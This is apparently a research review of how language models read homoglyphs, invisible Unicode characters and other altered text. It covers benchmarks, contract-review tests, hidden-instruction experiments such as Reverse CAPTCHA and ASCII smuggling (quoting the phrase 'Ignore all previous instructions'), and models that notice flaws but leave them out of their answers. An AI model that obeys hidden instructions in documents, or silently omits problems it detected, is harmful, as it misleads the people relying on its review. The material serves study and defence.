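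Larger models count letters more accurately. With four worked examples, the Qwen3.5 models counted the letters in a string correctly 69.8% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. Several models almost always identified correctly whether a string contained a given letter. Comparing two strings was much harder. When asked for the smallest number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another, GPT-OSS-20B was right 89.0% of the time, but no other model exceeded 43%.

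By late 2026, models of moderate size handle simple questions about the letters of short words well, especially with reasoning. They are less reliable on long words, exact positions and comparisons. An assistant that can run programs avoids these difficulties when it uses one, because a single line of code can count letters exactly. None of these benchmarks covers the leading proprietary models of late 2026, which are presumably better.

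### From ordinary letters to altered ones

Acharya and colleagues' results suggest a possible explanation for silent correction. If much of a model's usable information about letters appears only when someone asks for it, a model summarising a contract may never assemble the information that would reveal a Cyrillic "а". It could then fail to mention the letter in its summary but still identify it correctly when asked.

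This hypothesis goes well beyond the experiment. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, the words were short and correctly spelled, and the probes measured what was present in the model, not what it would output. Frontier models are much larger, and developers have trained them extensively to follow instructions and to reason. The signal that appeared on request grew with model size, while the information at the end of the neutral sentence stayed flat or declined. No one has shown that these trends continue in larger models, but if both did, a frontier model would be very good at answering questions about letters and no more likely to mention them unprompted.

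However, whether a word contains a particular letter remained fairly easy to detect without a question, and an alteration is more like a letter's presence than its count or position. The comparison is imperfect because the neutral sentence for that task named the letter, and a request for a summary would not.

In these experiments, a model has to recover information hidden by the token, such as the last letter of "cat". A homoglyph, such as a Cyrillic "а" in "damages", changes the tokens themselves, so the model may register that something is odd about the word without being asked about it or working out its spelling.

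## How models recover the meaning of altered text

A homoglyph breaks a word into unusual tokens, but language models often still understand the word. In paultendo's contract test, two models interpreted the text correctly after look-alikes replaced 57% of the lower-case letters. Models can do this because the remaining letters and the surrounding text usually leave only one plausible reading. Numbers and names are harder to recover because the surrounding text seldom determines them.

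### From broken tokens back to a word

Suppose a contract contains "The seller assumes all liability for damages", with a Cyrillic "а" at the start of "assumes". The toy tokeniser described earlier splits that word into "а", "s" and "sumes". None of these tokens means "takes on", so the model has to combine them to recover that meaning.

Models can recover a whole word from its separate tokens, a process researchers call detokenisation. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) studied it in words that a tokeniser had split into several ordinary tokens. In the first two layers, the last token of a word draws heavily on the word's earlier tokens. The model then appears to retrieve a representation of the whole word from its feed-forward weights, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. In most cases, the researchers could decode the full word from its last token after three to five layers,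 though some words took up to 15. They could not decode 23% of the words that normally take several tokens at any layer.

Many of these experiments take a word that is normally a single token, such as "table", and split it into pieces, such as "ta" and "ble". Researchers can then compare what the model computes from the pieces with what it computes from the single token, as *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) explains. The letters in these experiments are all correct, whereas the altered contract also contains a Cyrillic letter. The model may not need to interpret that letter, because "assumes" is the only common English word that "ssumes" resembles.

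The rest of the sentence also helps, but the model can use later words only after it reaches them. When it processes the altered "assumes", the only earlier words it has are "The seller". When it processes "all liability for damages", it can combine those words with the altered one, and when it answers a question about the clause, it can use the whole clause. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that models recover the meaning of scrambled words gradually, layer by layer, and rely mainly on the word's form. But people vary how much they rely on context depending on how badly the word is scrambled.

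In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) tested how well GPT-4o-mini could restore offensive tweets that used homoglyphs to avoid filters. In one method, they replaced every non-Latin character with a marker and had the model fill in the blanks. In the other, they left the homoglyphs in and had the model choose which ones to replace. The restored tweets had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.91 with blanks and 0.96 with homoglyphs, where 1 is the maximum. The remaining letters and the context were therefore enough to recover most of the text, and seeing the homoglyphs helped a little. An individual tweet could still contain a wrong name or number despite the high average.

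### Unusual tokens for unaltered text

A homoglyph changes both a word's letters and its tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the tokens alone by splitting unchanged text in unusual ways, such as "cat" into "c" and "at". These sequences rarely if ever appear in a model's training, because its tokeniser always splits the same word the same way.

They tested three models on 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept on average.

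| Model | Randomly chosen tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages cover tasks with very different results. With random tokens, Qwen lost only 1.8 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions but 16.8 points on the Winograd test, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. Splitting text into characters sometimes helped. For example, it raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, probably because it gave the model direct access to the spelling.

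This robustness comes from instruction tuning, the stage of training in which developers teach a model to answer requests. Before that stage, models that received one token per character produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways to find out which part of the training mattered. With the usual template, which separates the user's instruction from the model's response, 79% of the words in its answers were common English words, compared with 7% without the template.

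One explanation is that unusual tokens look like misspellings to a model. A model without instruction tuning continues a text in the same style, including the apparent mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model writes a fluent answer whatever the style of the request. Researchers tested this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks. The instruction-tuned version was right 92.0% of the time when asked to repeat a word split into unusual tokens and correct any typing errors. When given two words, one misspelled and the other correctly spelled but split into unusual tokens, it identified the misspelled word 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

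The model could therefore recover a word without being able to tell whether it was misspelled. If the same holds for homoglyphs, unusual tokens may indicate that something is wrong with a word but not what. The test used a small model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

### Typing errors, shuffled letters and invisible characters

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop people from pasting online exam questions into a chatbot to cheat. Their method, described in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserts one, two or three invisible characters after every character of the original text, including spaces. With one insertion per character, "the" becomes six tokens, three of which are noise.

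The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in words.

| Model | Clean text | One insertion | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
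| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The models score nearly the same on clean text, but with just one insertion their scores range from 10.0% to 88.5%. Ordinary benchmark results are a poor guide to how well a model handles altered text. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family.

A later version of the study also tested typing errors and shuffled letters. The typing errors replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("s" for "a") or with a similar-looking symbol ("@" for "a"). The results below are for Qwen3-30B without reasoning.

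| Share of words altered | Correct with typing errors | Correct with shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48.2% | 71.3% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 60.5% |
| 70% | 12.2% | 48.4% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 38.5% |

Shuffled letters are easier for a model to undo than typing errors, presumably because shuffling keeps every letter of the word, as in "lialibity" for "liability". A typing error replaces a letter with a misleading one. Some of the replacements were digits, such as "3" for "e", which a model could mistake for a quantity in a mathematics problem.

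These are extreme alterations. A contract with a few Cyrillic letters is far less damaged than a text with a typing error in every third word, so the low scores are not evidence that a few homoglyphs would prevent a model from understanding the contract.

### How models separate text from noise

Invisible characters break words into single letters and add noise between the letters. To separate these effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave models the clean problems with one token per character. Qwen3-32B still got 93.0% right, compared with 95.6% normally, and Llama 3.1 70B got 88.3%, compared with 93.6%. Only the smallest models lost a large share of their accuracy, so for larger models, most of the difficulty comes from the noise.

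Some models write out a clean copy of the problem before solving it. When the problems had one insertion per character, Qwen3-30B without its reasoning mode wrote a correct copy in 22.4% of its answers and a faulty copy in 44.9%. In the remaining 32.7%, it began solving the problem without copying it. It solved 93% of the problems it had copied correctly, 28% of those it had copied with errors and 33% of those it had not copied.

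Some problems may be easier both to copy and to solve, so these figures alone do not show that copying helps. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers told the model to remove the meaningless characters first. Its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and an example of a cleaned problem raised it to 78.8%. Llama 3.1 70B rarely made a copy on its own, and an example raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8%. Part of the gain may come from telling or showing the model that the text contains noise.

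The models do not appear to clean such a text by a rule, such as deleting every second character, as a person might. They wrote "the" as a single token instead of copying its letters one by one. They also did worse on longer texts, although a rule would work equally well at any length. When the researchers put an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each problem, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with one insertion fell from 43.4% to 5.2%. The same story without invisible characters made almost no difference.

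Zhuo and colleagues suggest that models instead filter out the noise gradually as the text passes through their layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on, and in Qwen3-14B the researchers found some that selected mainly visible characters. In Qwen3-30B, the internal activations for clean and altered problems had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in most layers. In the problem they examined more closely, the similarity fell as the altered text got longer, which fits the poor results on long texts. But they did not disable the attention heads to see whether recovery failed, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

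### Numbers and names

A word with one damaged letter usually has only one plausible reading, but a damaged digit could often be any of the ten, since a contract for $7,000 makes as much sense as one for $1,000.

Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, used this difference to make homework questions harder for chatbots. They first found that models easily repair familiar questions. One standard exercise is to determine whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational. When the researchers deleted the first "rational", the models put it back.

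They then added a number to the familiar question. The new version asked about the product of 7x and y, with a look-alike character in place of the "7". ChatGPT dropped the number and wrote a proof about xy. In another exercise, which normally starts with an 8-gallon jug of water, they replaced the "8" with a character that looks like a "6". Gemini still solved the problem for an 8-gallon jug. Either jug can supply the required four gallons, but the steps are different, so a student who copied the answer would describe pouring more water than the question provides.

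In both cases, the models replaced the unreadable character with whatever appeared in the familiar version of the question. Repeating the character sometimes helped. When a look-alike of "7" appeared four times in a series of fractions, ChatGPT interpreted it as π and correctly treated it as a constant throughout the calculation. When it appeared only once, ChatGPT's answer included a note that some symbols had not displayed properly, but the model assumed the standard series and treated the character as a "1".

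The researchers misled ChatGPT and Gemini on all 69 text-only questions they tried, changing about three characters on average. This doesn't mean that any altered digit will mislead a model, because the researchers chose look-alike characters that the models could not identify and made up to five attempts per question with ChatGPT and 12 with Gemini. Some questions needed no altered characters, which suggests that the models sometimes got the reworded question wrong without any look-alikes.

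Names cause a similar problem when a system has to match them exactly. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) studied automated trading systems that use language models to read financial headlines. Their system first matches a headline to a company's ticker, the short code for its shares, and then scores how negative or positive the headline is. They replaced Latin letters in the company names with Cyrillic look-alikes.

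FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, failed to match 5,957 of the 6,012 altered headlines. The sentiment scores changed much less. For nine headlines about Nvidia from one day, the largest change was 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, and no score changed sign. This does not show that FinBERT recovered the name, because the researchers had left intact words such as "surge", which carry most of the sentiment. When they instead added the hidden words "losses and layoffs", 65.6% of the scores changed sign.

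Other models matched more of the altered names, but most still did much worse than on clean headlines.

| Model | Clean headlines matched | Altered headlines matched |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% |

Rizvani and colleagues attribute o3's result to its ability to reason, which let it recognise and correct the Cyrillic letters. Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because o3 Pro and GPT-5 can also reason but still lost about half of their matches.

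In a simulation of 14 months of trading with FinBERT, altering one company's headlines on a single day reduced the total return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, from 19.22%. The effect ranged from a 17.7-point reduction to a 4.58-point increase. The system still made a profit on average, so its owners would have had little reason to suspect that it had missed any news.

### Languages other than English

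Most of these experiments used English, which models handle unusually well. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the main test of *Broken Tokens?* in 27 languages, varying the tokens but not the text. The table shows the average loss of accuracy over six tasks, relative to each model's normal score.

| Model | Random tokens | One token per character |
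|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Accuracy tended to fall more in languages whose words normally take more tokens. The extra length of the unusual sequences does not fully explain the loss. In a test limited to unusual sequences at most 5% longer than the normal ones, accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 45.6% to 41.1% in Basque, though it hardly changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%).

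Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3-8B on English questions split in many different ways, which they present as a remedy. Its average accuracy across all the languages rose from 71.8% to as much as 74.8% with random tokens, and from 78.3% to 81.8% with normal tokens. Accuracy with random tokens remained 8% to 9% lower, in relative terms, than with normal tokens, so the training made the model better at the task but not noticeably less sensitive to unusual tokens.

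When Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible characters into a Chinese translation of the mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B did better than on the English originals. They suggest this is because each Chinese character carries more information than an English letter. None of these studies tested homoglyphs in languages such as Hungarian, but the results with unusual tokens suggest that models would recover fewer altered words in them than in English.

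### What a correct answer reveals about the text

When a model recovers the meaning of altered text, its answer lacks the error that could have revealed the alteration, so a correct answer is very weak evidence that the text was intact.

The better a model is at recovering altered text, the weaker a correct answer is as evidence that the text was unaltered. DeepSeek-Reasoner solves 94.4% of clean mathematics problems and 88.5% of those with one invisible character after every visible one. If half of a large set of problems were altered this way, 88.5 / (88.5 + 94.4), or about 48%, of the problems it solved would be altered, so a correct answer would lower the probability of an alteration only from 50% to 48%. For Llama 3.1 70B, which solves 10.0% of the altered problems, a correct answer would lower that probability to about 10%.

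When a model recovers the meaning of altered text, the altered tokens remain in its input, so it may still be able to find a substituted Cyrillic letter if someone asks about it, unless another program restored the text first.

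## When models report an alteration and when they correct it silently

Few experiments have measured both how often models report an alteration unprompted and whether they can find it when asked. The most direct are the contract tests that paultendo had published by February 2026.

### The contract tests

The tests in *The new DDoS* started from the worry that someone could make an AI reviewer leave out clauses of a contract by replacing letters in them with look-alikes. paultendo tested GPT-5.2, a faster version of it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet.

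One of the three documents was a software licence with terms that should worry a customer, such as a $10,000 cap on liability and a waiver of jury trial. Another was a consulting contract that imposed unlimited liability and a 24-month non-compete clause on the consultant. The third was a medical leaflet that told heart attack patients what to do after leaving hospital.

The review prompt required a summary of each clause, a list of the clauses that created financial risk, and the specific terms that defined each risk. It did not mention unusual characters. Because the model had to give specific terms, a vague summary could not conceal a missed term.

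In the simplest tests, paultendo replaced one letter in each of 3 or 12 important words in a contract, such as the "a" in "liability" and the "e" in "indemnify", with its Cyrillic look-alike. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet covered all 23 sub-clauses in every version. Sonnet mentioned an average of 26.2 out of 30 risk terms with the clean contract, 22.0 with 3 altered letters and 28.0 with 12. Since the average was highest with 12 altered letters, the drop with 3 was probably ordinary variation.

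A harder test altered words that were essential to a clause's meaning. Clause 5.1 of the consulting contract stated that the consultant's liability "shall not be limited to the total fees paid". A model that missed the "not" would report a cap on liability that the contract did not contain.

| Word | Altered form | Times altered |
|---|---|---|
| not | поŧ | 9 |
| non (as in "non-refundable") | поп | 2 |
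| worldwide | ᵂorꟾꝱᵂİꝱe | 2 |
| without | ᵂİŧɦouŧ | 1 |
| final | ƭİпaꟾ | 1 |
| waives | ᵂaİveᵴ | 1 |

Both models interpreted every scored word correctly in all five runs, scoring 70 out of 70 each. The scoring evidently covered only 14 of the 16 altered words, since all 16 would have given a total of 80. Both models also described the liability in clause 5.1 as unlimited in every run.

GPT-5.2 did not tell the user about the odd characters in any of the five reviews, while Sonnet mentioned them in four. In a related test, Sonnet warned that a clause heading contained corrupted characters, identified the heading as "LIABILITY AND NEGLIGENCE", and added that the alteration might be intentional. It then completed the review.

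To test whether GPT-5.2 could detect the characters, paultendo dropped the review prompt and asked the model directly whether the document contained non-standard characters, encoding anomalies, homoglyphs or other signs of manipulation. This time GPT-5.2 listed all six altered forms, identified the Cyrillic "п" in "not", and advised against relying on the document. In a version with look-alikes for 57% of the lower-case letters, it found 13 different substitutions.

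| Result for the consulting contract | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered words interpreted correctly | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Reviews that mentioned the alteration | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Found the alteration when asked directly | Yes | Yes |

GPT-5.2 was therefore capable of prompted detection but made no unprompted reports, which is silent correction.

The medical leaflet tested whether the models had relied on the predictable language of contracts. It contained 28 instances of "not", in warnings such as "Do not stop this medication early". Stopping early could cause a fatal blood clot. Both models interpreted all 28 correctly in three runs, both when only the "not"s were altered and when 54% of all lower-case letters were. Sonnet also warned that a screen reader might mispronounce the altered "not" and so reverse an instruction, though it is unclear which prompt produced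 this warning.

Unusual characters could also stop a review. When paultendo placed blocks of look-alike gibberish before and after a contract, Sonnet refused to process it in every run, even when the contract was clean. GPT-5.2 reviewed it normally. A refusal alerts the user that something is wrong, but it is less useful than a report because it doesn't identify the problem or provide the review.

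### How much the contract tests establish

The person who ran the tests also offers namespace-guard, a free program for detecting look-alikes, and so has some interest in presenting look-alikes as a danger. But the tests contradicted the original worry that models would misread the contracts, and the code, documents and raw results are public.

paultendo ran each version only three to five times, and the runs were not independent. They used temperature 0, a setting at which a model almost always chooses the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt produces nearly the same answer. Five silent reviews may therefore be little more evidence than one, and all five used the same contract. The runs show that GPT-5.2 can leave such an alteration unreported and that Sonnet can report it, but they can't reliably estimate how often either happens. Even five independent runs would leave a wide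 margin of error.

The documents were also synthetic and short. The consulting contract had 95 lines, whereas paultendo says real contracts run 50 to 200 pages. A few altered words might be harder to find in a contract that long.

The choice of letters also matters. The look-alikes in the table match ordinary letters in Geneva, an Apple font, but in many other fonts a reader would see the bar through the "ŧ" or the small raised "ᵂ". These characters are also much rarer than Cyrillic "а". A model that reports "ᵂİŧɦouŧ" might not report "liability" with a single Cyrillic letter. The study gives no reporting rate for contracts altered only this way.

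Nobody tested the direct question on the clean contract, so there is no false-alarm rate. GPT-5.2 named the altered words and some of the letters, which is better evidence than a simple "yes", but it might still invent problems in a clean document. The question also mentioned homoglyphs, and a vaguer one might have led to fewer detections.

Other work suggests that models sometimes miss alterations even when asked about them. When Alexander and colleagues asked popular chatbots about possible look-alikes for their homework questions, the models recognised many of them, but most could not identify one version of "7" that people read easily. The kind of error also matters. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6, could find errors in written reasoning about images. The models identified every contradiction and 95.6% of invented details, but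 only 28.4% of omissions. If this carries over to damaged text, a missing ligature could be harder to find than a foreign letter, even when a model is asked directly.

### Harm to software that reads characters literally

Besides search and screen readers, paultendo lists software for patient records, legal compliance and finding evidence in lawsuits as systems that could miss an altered keyword. A reviewer that silently corrects the text makes this worse because the document then appears to have no problems. The argument is sound for any program that compares exact characters, but the contract tests included no such programs, so they do not show how often these failures occur in practice.

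*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes attackers who hid words from email filters by splitting them with invisible characters. Words such as "funding" still looked normal to recipients. According to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026), Microsoft's detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day.

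The damage was limited because filters do not depend on keywords alone. BugsToday's *Phishers Are Hiding Inside Text You Can't See* (2026) reports a peak of 2.37 million messages in one day, but also that other checks, such as those on links and the sender's reputation, caught more than 99% of the messages. A records system that searches only for exact words would lack this protection.

### Following a hidden message without reporting it

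The spammers used tag characters, which are invisible Unicode characters that correspond to the ASCII characters. Tag characters can also spell out a whole message that people cannot see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models would follow such messages.

Each test was a trivia question with an invisible instruction, such as "Reply VIOLET", between its first two words. The instruction always asked for a wrong answer. Graves encoded the instructions in two ways. One used a tag character for each letter, so "R" (U+0052) became U+E0052. The other wrote each letter as eight binary digits, with a zero-width space for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1, so the 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" became 96 invisible ones.

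Graves tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some tests gave the model no hint, some named the invisible code points, and some explained how to decode them. Graves ran every version with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 answers. An answer counted as following the message if it contained only the hidden answer.

| Condition | Share of answers that followed the hidden message |
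|---|---|
| No hint, no tool | At most 1.1% for any model |
| No hint, with the tool | 0% to 11% |
| Full decoding instructions, with the tool | Up to 98–100% in the most susceptible cases |

The tool made such a difference because a short program can decode the characters exactly. The more effective encoding differed between models. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the messages in binary but almost none in tag characters. Opus 4 followed all of those in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in binary. Graves suspects that this is due to differences between the companies' tokenisers or training data, but did not test this.

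Averaged over all the hidden messages, the tool raised Sonnet 4's rate from 16.9% to 71.2% and GPT-5.2's from 0.1% to 20.6%. Graves also ranks the models by a rate labelled "tools ON", which is 47.4% for Sonnet 4 and 10.3% for GPT-5.2. These are close to the midpoints of the earlier pairs, about 44% and 10%, so despite its label, this rate appears to combine the answers with and without the tool.

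Reverse CAPTCHA measures whether models follow a hidden message, not whether they detect it. A model that found the message, warned the user and answered the visible question would count as not following it, just like a model that detected nothing. The 1.1% figure is therefore no evidence that models failed to detect the invisible characters. A model that gives only the hidden answer, however, has both decoded the message and followed it.

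Some models probably decoded messages but declined to follow them. When the message began "Ignore all previous instructions", Opus 4 followed it 23.9% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the plain wording, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 11.8% to 6.1%. The rates for the plain wording appear to include the tests without hints, where almost no model followed the message, so comparing the two wordings under the same conditions would probably show a larger fall. Part of the fall may occur because the longer message is harder to decode without the tool. Sonnet 4's rate rose from 43.7% to 59.6%, but including the tests without hints in the plain-wording rate could explain some or all of that rise.

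### Unprompted reports in a later test

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes a November test in which assistants from two companies reported hidden text without being asked to look for it. The test used two algebra quizzes that looked identical, but the text layer of one also contained an invisible sixth problem and instructions to AI systems, such as a request to identify themselves. Howard gave each PDF to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex in a new session and asked for a complete answer sheet, without mentioning hidden text.

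Both assistants solved the sixth problem and said that it was in the text layer but not in the visible quiz. Neither followed the hidden request to identify itself, and Codex said it treated the embedded notes as "document content, not instructions". Neither added a sixth problem on the clean quiz.

To make these reports, the assistants had to compare the text layer with the page to some extent, which the PDF services in Liu and Ming's tests had often failed to do. But Howard's hidden text was far more conspicuous than a changed name or amount, because an assistant has to decide whether to answer an extra problem, and a note addressed to an AI is strange in a school quiz. Howard recorded only one run per assistant for each quiz, so the result shows that such reports occur but not how often.

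No one appears to have published similar tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 may not hold for their successors.

### Why a model may stay silent

There are at least four plausible explanations for silent correction, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The task does not ask for a report | A general request, such as "mention anything unusual", should make the same model report the same alteration |
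| Noisy training text makes repair normal | Models should tend to repair errors even against instructions, especially common kinds of error |
| Mentioning trivia is unhelpful | Models should report more when the stakes are higher, and their reasoning may mention alterations that their answers omit |
| The signal is weak until a question calls for it | The reasoning should not mention the alteration either, and a single altered letter should go unreported more often than many |

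More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model. GPT-5.2's results with the two prompts are consistent with the explanation that the review task did not request a report of alterations. They are also consistent with a weak signal, because the direct question both requested a report and directed the model to the characters.

Larger experiments confirm that asking models to check for errors affects whether they report them. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models mathematics questions with images and planted errors. Each question came in two versions, one with an added instruction to check the premises for errors. The errors included bad wording, such as saying that a car "travels for 60 m and 2 hours".

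| Model | Wording errors found unprompted | Wording errors found when asked | All errors found unprompted | All errors found when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 56.3% | 4.7% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 33.7% | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.7% | 50.3% | 22.0% | 57.7% |
| Grok 3 | 14.7% | 55.7% | 15.1% | 58.1% |

The instruction greatly increased the number of reports, but the models still missed around half of the errors. These are older models, and the planted errors affect a question's meaning, which a homoglyph does not. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 received the same review prompt, but only Sonnet 4.6 reported the altered contract, so the absence of a request also cannot explain that difference.

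Training on noisy text could explain why models repair errors so readily. Web text contains many misspellings, and a model predicts the next words better if it treats "teh" as "the". Models also seem to have difficulty leaving errors in text. In an example from *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a model had to introduce typing errors into six adjectives but altered only some of them. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), two small models made extra mistakes on altered text, and an instruction to transcribe every error exactly reduced those extra mistakes by only 30% to 50%.

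This tendency is inconsistent, however. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, describes a model that corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". Noisy training text is a better explanation for why models correct words than for why they don't report it, because a model could correct a word and still mention it. It also explains the correction of ordinary typing errors better than the correction of rare letters such as "ꝱ", which seldom appear in English words in training text.

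Models can also recover from an error without saying so. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' own reasoning about school mathematics problems. Three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer 55% to 78% of the time while the reasoning still contained the error. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6% of cases. A small Qwen3 model did so in 42.7% of cases, so models differ in whether they state a correction as well as in whether they make one. The errors were in the models' own reasoning rather than in a user's document, so this is only an analogy for altered text.

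### Errors found in the reasoning but missing from the answer

Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to separate two of the explanations. If the model mentions an error in its reasoning but not in its answer, a weak signal cannot explain the omission.

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and answers in this way, using 3,146 questions, most of them with images, that were unanswerable because of contradictions, missing information or other flaws. It counted a flaw as detected only if the model explicitly pointed it out, so a silent correction was a miss. Fourteen models pointed out an average of 33.2% of the flaws.

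The researchers could also examine the reasoning of five models. In their reasoning, these models identified an average of 47% of the flaws, but they mentioned only 28% in their answers, so many of the unreported flaws had been detected. On average, the models left 46% of the flaws they detected out of their answers. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision.

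This only partly supports the idea that models leave out trivia. The flaws were not trivial, because they made the questions unanswerable, and a helpful assistant should have mentioned them. Li and colleagues attribute the omissions to a tendency to comply with the request. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) similarly suggests that training models to be helpful and concise can work against exact copying, but it does not measure this effect.

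Training probably affects how readily a model reports problems. In MMPCBench, three Qwen3-VL models of very different sizes pointed out 53% to 60% of the flaws, while three Gemma 3 models pointed out only 19% to 27%. Model family predicted this rate better than size did. Every question in the benchmark is flawed, however, so a tendency to criticise any question would raise a model's score and could explain part of the Qwen models' lead.

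Developers can also decide that a model should volunteer such information. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, says that Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one a user asked about. A foreign letter in a contract is a similar case. This guidance could have contributed to Sonnet 4.6's reports, but nobody has tested that. Codex's report in Howard's quiz shows that this behaviour is not unique to Claude.

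### Whether the signal is present without a question

Acharya and colleagues found that questions bring out information about letters, which makes it plausible that a model has only a weak signal of an error. A study of Korean typing errors is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation, in which the model has almost no usable sign of an error until someone asks.

Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, so a typing error can change a letter inside a block or leave a loose letter beside it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) introduced such errors into multiple-choice questions and asked four small open models only for the answers. They then trained a probe on each model's internal activations to distinguish altered questions from clean ones.

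The probe could usually tell altered questions from clean ones even when the kind of error was not in its training data. Given one altered question and one clean one, it would rate the altered one as more suspicious about 91% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. The activations shifted even when the model answered correctly, so the probe was not merely detecting questions the model got wrong. It did worst when the error removed the last letter of a block, which always leaves another valid syllable.

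The models therefore contained a signal that something was wrong, although nobody had asked them to look for errors. They may not have been able to describe the error. The errors were also frequent, affecting 5% to 25% of the syllables in each question, and one Cyrillic letter in a long contract could produce a much fainter signal.

In the contract tests, Sonnet reported the altered words during an ordinary review, so its signal was strong enough to reach the answer without a direct question. GPT-5.2 may have had an equally strong signal and left it out of its review, or a weaker one that a direct question amplified. Its reasoning during the review could help distinguish these possibilities, but paultendo scored only the final answers.

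## What changes when the model reads the page as an image

In the contract that displayed "Maryland" but stored "Delaware", a model reading an image of the page would receive "Maryland". Images could therefore help with the altered fonts that misled so many platforms. They cannot reveal that a letter is Cyrillic if it looks exactly like a Latin one, however, and vision-language models (VLMs) sometimes replace a word on the page with a more likely one.

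### From image patches to words

A VLM's vision encoder converts patches of the image into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers much like the embeddings of text tokens. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) describes two designs. Some models have a separately trained encoder and a small layer that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, a step that may lose fine detail. Others process image and text tokens together in one network. Either way, the model then writes its answer one token at a time, drawing on the image and what it has already written.

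When a model reads a dense page as an image, each visual token has to represent several characters. Google's *Media resolution* lists a default of 560 visual tokens per PDF page for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. On a page of 3,500 characters, that is about six characters per token. Developers can choose between 280 and 1,120 tokens.

Traditional OCR mostly matches shapes to characters. A vision-language model (VLM) has also learned which words are likely, and this can outweigh the image. Suppose a page contains the typing error "cluase", and the image alone favours that spelling over "clause" by 1,000 to one. If "clause" is 100,000 times as common in ordinary text, the combined odds favour "clause" by 100 to one. A VLM does not do this calculation explicitly, but the example shows why it is more likely to correct an error when the image is blurred or the correct word is very common.

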